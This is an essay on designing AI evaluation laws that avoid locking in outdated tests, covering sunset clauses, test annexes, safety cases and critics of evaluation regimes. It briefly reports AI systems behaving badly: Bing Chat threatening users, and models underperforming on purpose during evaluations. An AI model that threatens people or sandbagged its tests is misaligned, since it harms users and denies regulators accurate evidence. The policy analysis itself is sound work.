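*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned when he vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, argues that early choices about a technology can constrain it for decades. Its main example is the internet, whose first protocols were written for a small community of users who trusted each other. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a student, spread to 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day, but the weaknesses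 it exposed remained. By 2002 many more groups depended on the network, and the security flaws had "effectively become locked in".

The example of the internet supports early attention to safety more than it supports an early choice of test. Computers on a network have to follow the same protocol to communicate, so nobody can switch alone, but two AI companies can take different tests and both still sell their models. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its release. They also advise lawmakers to plan for changing their thresholds and, if necessary, to replace the metric.

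The California study took the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international review of AI safety. In the review's second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that governments face this dilemma because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. In one study the review cites, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so requiring those benchmarks by law would not have revealed the problem.

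Lawmakers can write the law so that a weak test is easier to replace, but they cannot undo a catastrophe that nobody tested for.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that waiting may not produce the missing evidence, because companies hold much of it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

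One paper lists 15 process measures, including model registration, incident reports and outside risk assessments. In its February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, none fully required the outside assessments.

Their argument depends on process rules being informative and putting little burden on developers. They point out that leading developers had already promised to do much of what they propose, which supports the claim about burden. It is less certain that the rules would be informative. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that responsible-AI work had become more routine, but staff often lacked the training and support to do it well. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put real accountability ahead of procedural compliance. Most of the studies relied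 on interviews, so they are better evidence of what staff experience than of what a legal duty achieves.

A required test is a process rule if the developer only has to publish the result, but it can become a substantive rule if lawmakers later make the model's release depend on that result. Casper and colleagues reply that lawmakers would make this change only if the evidence persuaded them. But in school testing, Congress attached sanctions to state tests a year after researchers had warned of inflated scores in Texas. The case for an early duty to test and publish is still strong, and such a duty does not require lawmakers to lock in a particular test.

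### Who should write the technical details

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including writers and users of technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard. If METR's latest doubling time held, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow 32-fold in 18 months and about a thousandfold in 36.

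Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should concentrate on well-established matters, such as how a company manages risk. They say faster organisations, such as AI safety institutes and industry groups, should write the detailed methods for testing new models, in partnership with the standards bodies.

The institutes and METR have revised their tests quickly, but it is less clear whether they would also be fair. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that large technology companies placed experts on several national committees, each of which has a vote at ISO. An industry group may not even have the safeguard of national voting. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) recount in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that groups of private firms sped up standard-setting from the 1980s by skipping much of the consultation.

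Some interviewees said that wider participation slowed the work because newcomers reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed. Roberts and Ziosi studied only one subject, fairness in language models, and do not claim that their findings apply everywhere. People disagree far more about what fairness means than about whether a model broke into a server, so a committee might settle a cyber test sooner.

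### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes sunset clauses and automatic reviews to keep obsolete rules from staying in force through inertia. Congress's delay in reauthorizing No Child Left Behind showed that a renewal date alone is not enough to prevent this.

The strongest objection to a sunset clause is that opponents can repeal the rule by doing nothing. A divided legislature might let all testing lapse even though most members want some testing. Lawmakers can avoid this by making the duty to test permanent and giving only the named test an expiry date.

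Results can expire as well. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when key conditions change. A major new release or a serious incident would lead to a fresh review. Aviation already has a similar rule in DO-330, a standard for the software tools used to develop aircraft systems. It defines which changes require new approval, and the applicant has to prove that a change is harmless (*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026).

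Expiry triggered by a change to a model works only if someone reports the change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined audits of language models that companies use through an outside provider. In both cases it could check, the provider had not kept to its own published notice period. This kind of expiry therefore probably needs a legal duty to announce model changes.

Scheduled reviews are more common than expiry dates, and the EU's code of practice and California's frontier law both include such reviews. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring AI laws, gives its top mark to laws that also trigger a review after specific technological advances. For example, a law could trigger a review once three models score above 90 per cent on the required test.

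Reviewers can still leave an outdated test in place, and they may lack the information to judge it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that weak monitoring after release undermines the parts of the EU's AI Act that rely on current technical judgement, and that better drafting alone cannot solve this. Regular reviews also give opponents repeated chances to weaken the testing duty itself. A narrower question, such as whether the named test still distinguishes between models, would give them less opportunity to do so.

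### Leaving the choice of test open

A law can require current evaluation methods, as Article 55 of the EU AI Act does, so that nobody has to amend it when a benchmark saturates.

A duty to use state-of-the-art tests is hard to enforce. Suppose a developer can choose between two virology tests, and its model would show worrying ability on only one of them. If the developer reports only the reassuring result, the regulator has to prove that the other test was the state of the art on the day of release.

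The deeper problem, according to Abdu and Jacobs, is that AI companies often create evaluations before there is an agreed standard, and policymakers then treat those evaluations as if they were agreed standards. In other fields, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs want AI to follow the same order, with procedures that give the public a say in the standard. Before anyone chooses a test, a legislature could do part of this by stating what the test must measure, for instance whether a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

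Listing the accepted tests in **an annex** is more reliable. The statute states the duty, and an agency keeps the list and can amend it by itself. The European Commission used a comparable power to replace the EU's car test, although that still took ten years.

Companies can fairly object that they will not know which test they will face. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations would cut costs and help new firms enter the market. Much of that benefit could come from a common format for running tests and reporting results that stayed the same when the questions changed. A notice period would also help. AI companies need less warning about a test for dangerous abilities than carmakers need about a fuel test, because AI companies should not be training their models for it.

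An agency that dislikes regulation could also fill the annex with trivial tests. Lawmakers can require the agency to publish reasons that a court can review, and to show that each replacement is at least as informative as the test it replaces. Requiring the two tests to agree instead would preserve the old test's errors.

**Referring to the latest edition** of a standard would save the agency from amending the law whenever the standard is revised. In the EU, the Commission has to assess and cite every new edition. This caution is understandable, since an automatic reference lets a private committee change a legal duty. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that well-paid industry representatives spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. As a compromise, a new edition could take effect after, say, 90 days unless the agency objects. The newer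 test would then replace the old one by default, but updates would still come only as fast as the committee could write them.

### Running two tests and paying for trials

A regulator can run the old and new tests side by side for a while to preserve the record of results. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress did this in 1988 to explain an anomaly in its reading results, and the EU calculated old-test values for new cars until the end of 2020.

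The main objection to double testing is the expense. If ten developers each release three models a year and a test costs 100,000 dollars per model, a year of double testing adds 3 million dollars. If the agency instead runs the new test on ten models that have already taken the old one, it spends 1 million dollars and can still link the results of the two tests. It would need access to those older models, so the law would have to require developers to keep copies.

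Trials take place before anyone knows whether a new test is any good. The federal waivers for innovative school tests gave states no money and required them to show that the new results were comparable with the old. An AI regulator could instead pay several research groups to build candidate tests and choose among them on validity rather than comparability with the old test, for example by checking which one best predicts the findings of a longer expert examination.

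A developer might join such a trial to escape the existing test. The regulator can prevent this by keeping that test in force and giving the trial results no legal effect. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar separation for AI systems that inform decisions about people. A regulator could authorise a controlled evaluation of such a system without letting the system make disputed decisions against anyone.

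The groups that build the tests will also want the government to adopt them. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, warns that the same funders often support testing organisations and the policy groups that campaign for required tests. A regulator should therefore have someone else judge the candidate tests.

### Safety cases in place of a fixed test

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s. For an AI model, the argument might run as follows:

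1. The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help.
2. If it can, its safeguards will refuse the request.
3. If the safeguards fail, monitoring will detect the attack in time to stop it.

The developer supports each step with whatever evidence it has. If a benchmark behind the first step saturates, the developer has to find better evidence or rely more on the other two steps, but the law stays the same.

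The limits of testing are another reason to use safety cases. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because a model that fails a task may succeed with a better prompt or tool. Any conclusion about safety therefore depends on assumptions, which they want developers to state and justify.

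The objection to safety cases is that an official has to judge a long argument written by a company that knows far more about the model. They are also harder to compare than test scores. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet numerical reliability limits, but Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI. For now, a safety case would probably work best alongside a few common tests that outsiders can check.

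### An example clause

The following invented clause combines several of these options:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer must find out whether the model can attack a defended computer network without human help, and publish a summary of the evidence.
2. The developer must use a test listed in the annex, or another test that an approved assessor considers at least as informative.
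3. The agency may amend the annex after 30 days of public comment. A new test takes effect 60 days after the agency publishes it.
4. A test expires after 12 months unless the agency renews it and gives reasons. It expires earlier, with 60 days' notice, if models from three developers score above 90 per cent or if the agency finds that it no longer tells models apart.
5. If no listed test is in force, an approved outside assessor chooses the method, and the developer may not release the model until the assessor has reported.
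6. The agency runs each new test on at least five models that took the old one, and publishes both sets of scores.

Suppose test A takes effect on 1 January, when the best model scores 35 per cent. On 1 September a third developer's model passes 90 per cent, so test A will expire on 31 October. The agency proposes test B the same day, takes comments until 1 October and publishes the final version on 8 October. Test B takes effect on 7 December.

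That leaves a gap of 37 days. A developer that wants to release a model in November has to hire an outside assessor, who might use a draft of test B or spend several weeks trying to break into a practice network with the model's help. An outside assessment is slower and less predictable than a listed test, so developers have a reason to want the agency to replace test A on time.

The agency also runs test B on five older models:

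| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 4% |
| 2 | 58% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 15% |
| 4 | 93% | 22% |
| 5 | 94% | 41% |

Models 3 and 5 scored almost the same on test A but very differently on test B. The table preserves some of the record, although five models are too few for a precise conversion. Because the agency produces the scores, developers cannot distort them as carmakers did when the EU converted its emissions targets.

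Under a fixed 24-month review, the saturated test A would have stayed in force for another 16 months.

The clause has weaknesses. A high score on this test hurts a developer, so developers would rather stay below 90 per cent, and Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations. The fourth paragraph therefore also lets the agency retire a test on other evidence. The fifth paragraph discourages repeal by neglect, because an empty annex leads to a stricter procedure. But it works only if there are enough approved assessors, and they could become careless too. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and propose that a non-profit body oversee the auditors under government-approved standards.

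### Critics of evaluation-based regulation

Some critics think governments should not build AI policy around tests at all. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, makes three main arguments. The first is that tests achieve little unless a law restricts models found to be dangerous. The second is that tests leave the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe. The third is that testers depend on AI companies for access to models, and staff move back and forth between the testers and the companies.

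The first argument is partly out of date. The essay says that no laws require outside audits and action after worrying results. Since then, Illinois has required yearly compliance audits, and the EU has gained the power to order recalls. But the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois still do not make a model's release depend on a test result. Leicht worries about the same gap for a different reason, which is that people get used to ignoring alarming results if testers keep publishing them and companies release the models anyway. Leicht suggests that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, such as "don't release this at all".

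Readers who replied to the essay argued that testing organisations make stricter laws easier to pass, because legislators can require companies to work with testers who already exist. One compared this with American drug regulation, which developed over decades before Congress in 1962 required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. The same reader granted that movement of staff between regulators and industry is a problem, but pointed out that financial regulation has it too because expertise is scarce. The worry about access is harder to answer, because the British institute lost access to new models for a time in 2026.

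Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, defends imperfect tests, arguing that policymakers would otherwise decide with even less evidence. Manheim also observes that the tests change faster than the frameworks that use them, which is a reason to keep the two separate in law.

The argument about the burden of proof matters most for lock-in. A law could make every test easy to replace and still commit a government to testing as its main safeguard, with agencies, budgets and careers that depend on it. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can rule out a dangerous ability, replacing one test with another will never be enough. The fifth paragraph of the example clause moves slightly towards the critics' position by making the developer wait when no adequate test exists, but the critics would require positive proof of safety before development continues.

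Even a ban on models with dangerous abilities would probably depend on tests, because it would need some way to identify those models. A ban based on the amount of computation used in training would not need tests, but lawmakers would have to keep the threshold up to date.
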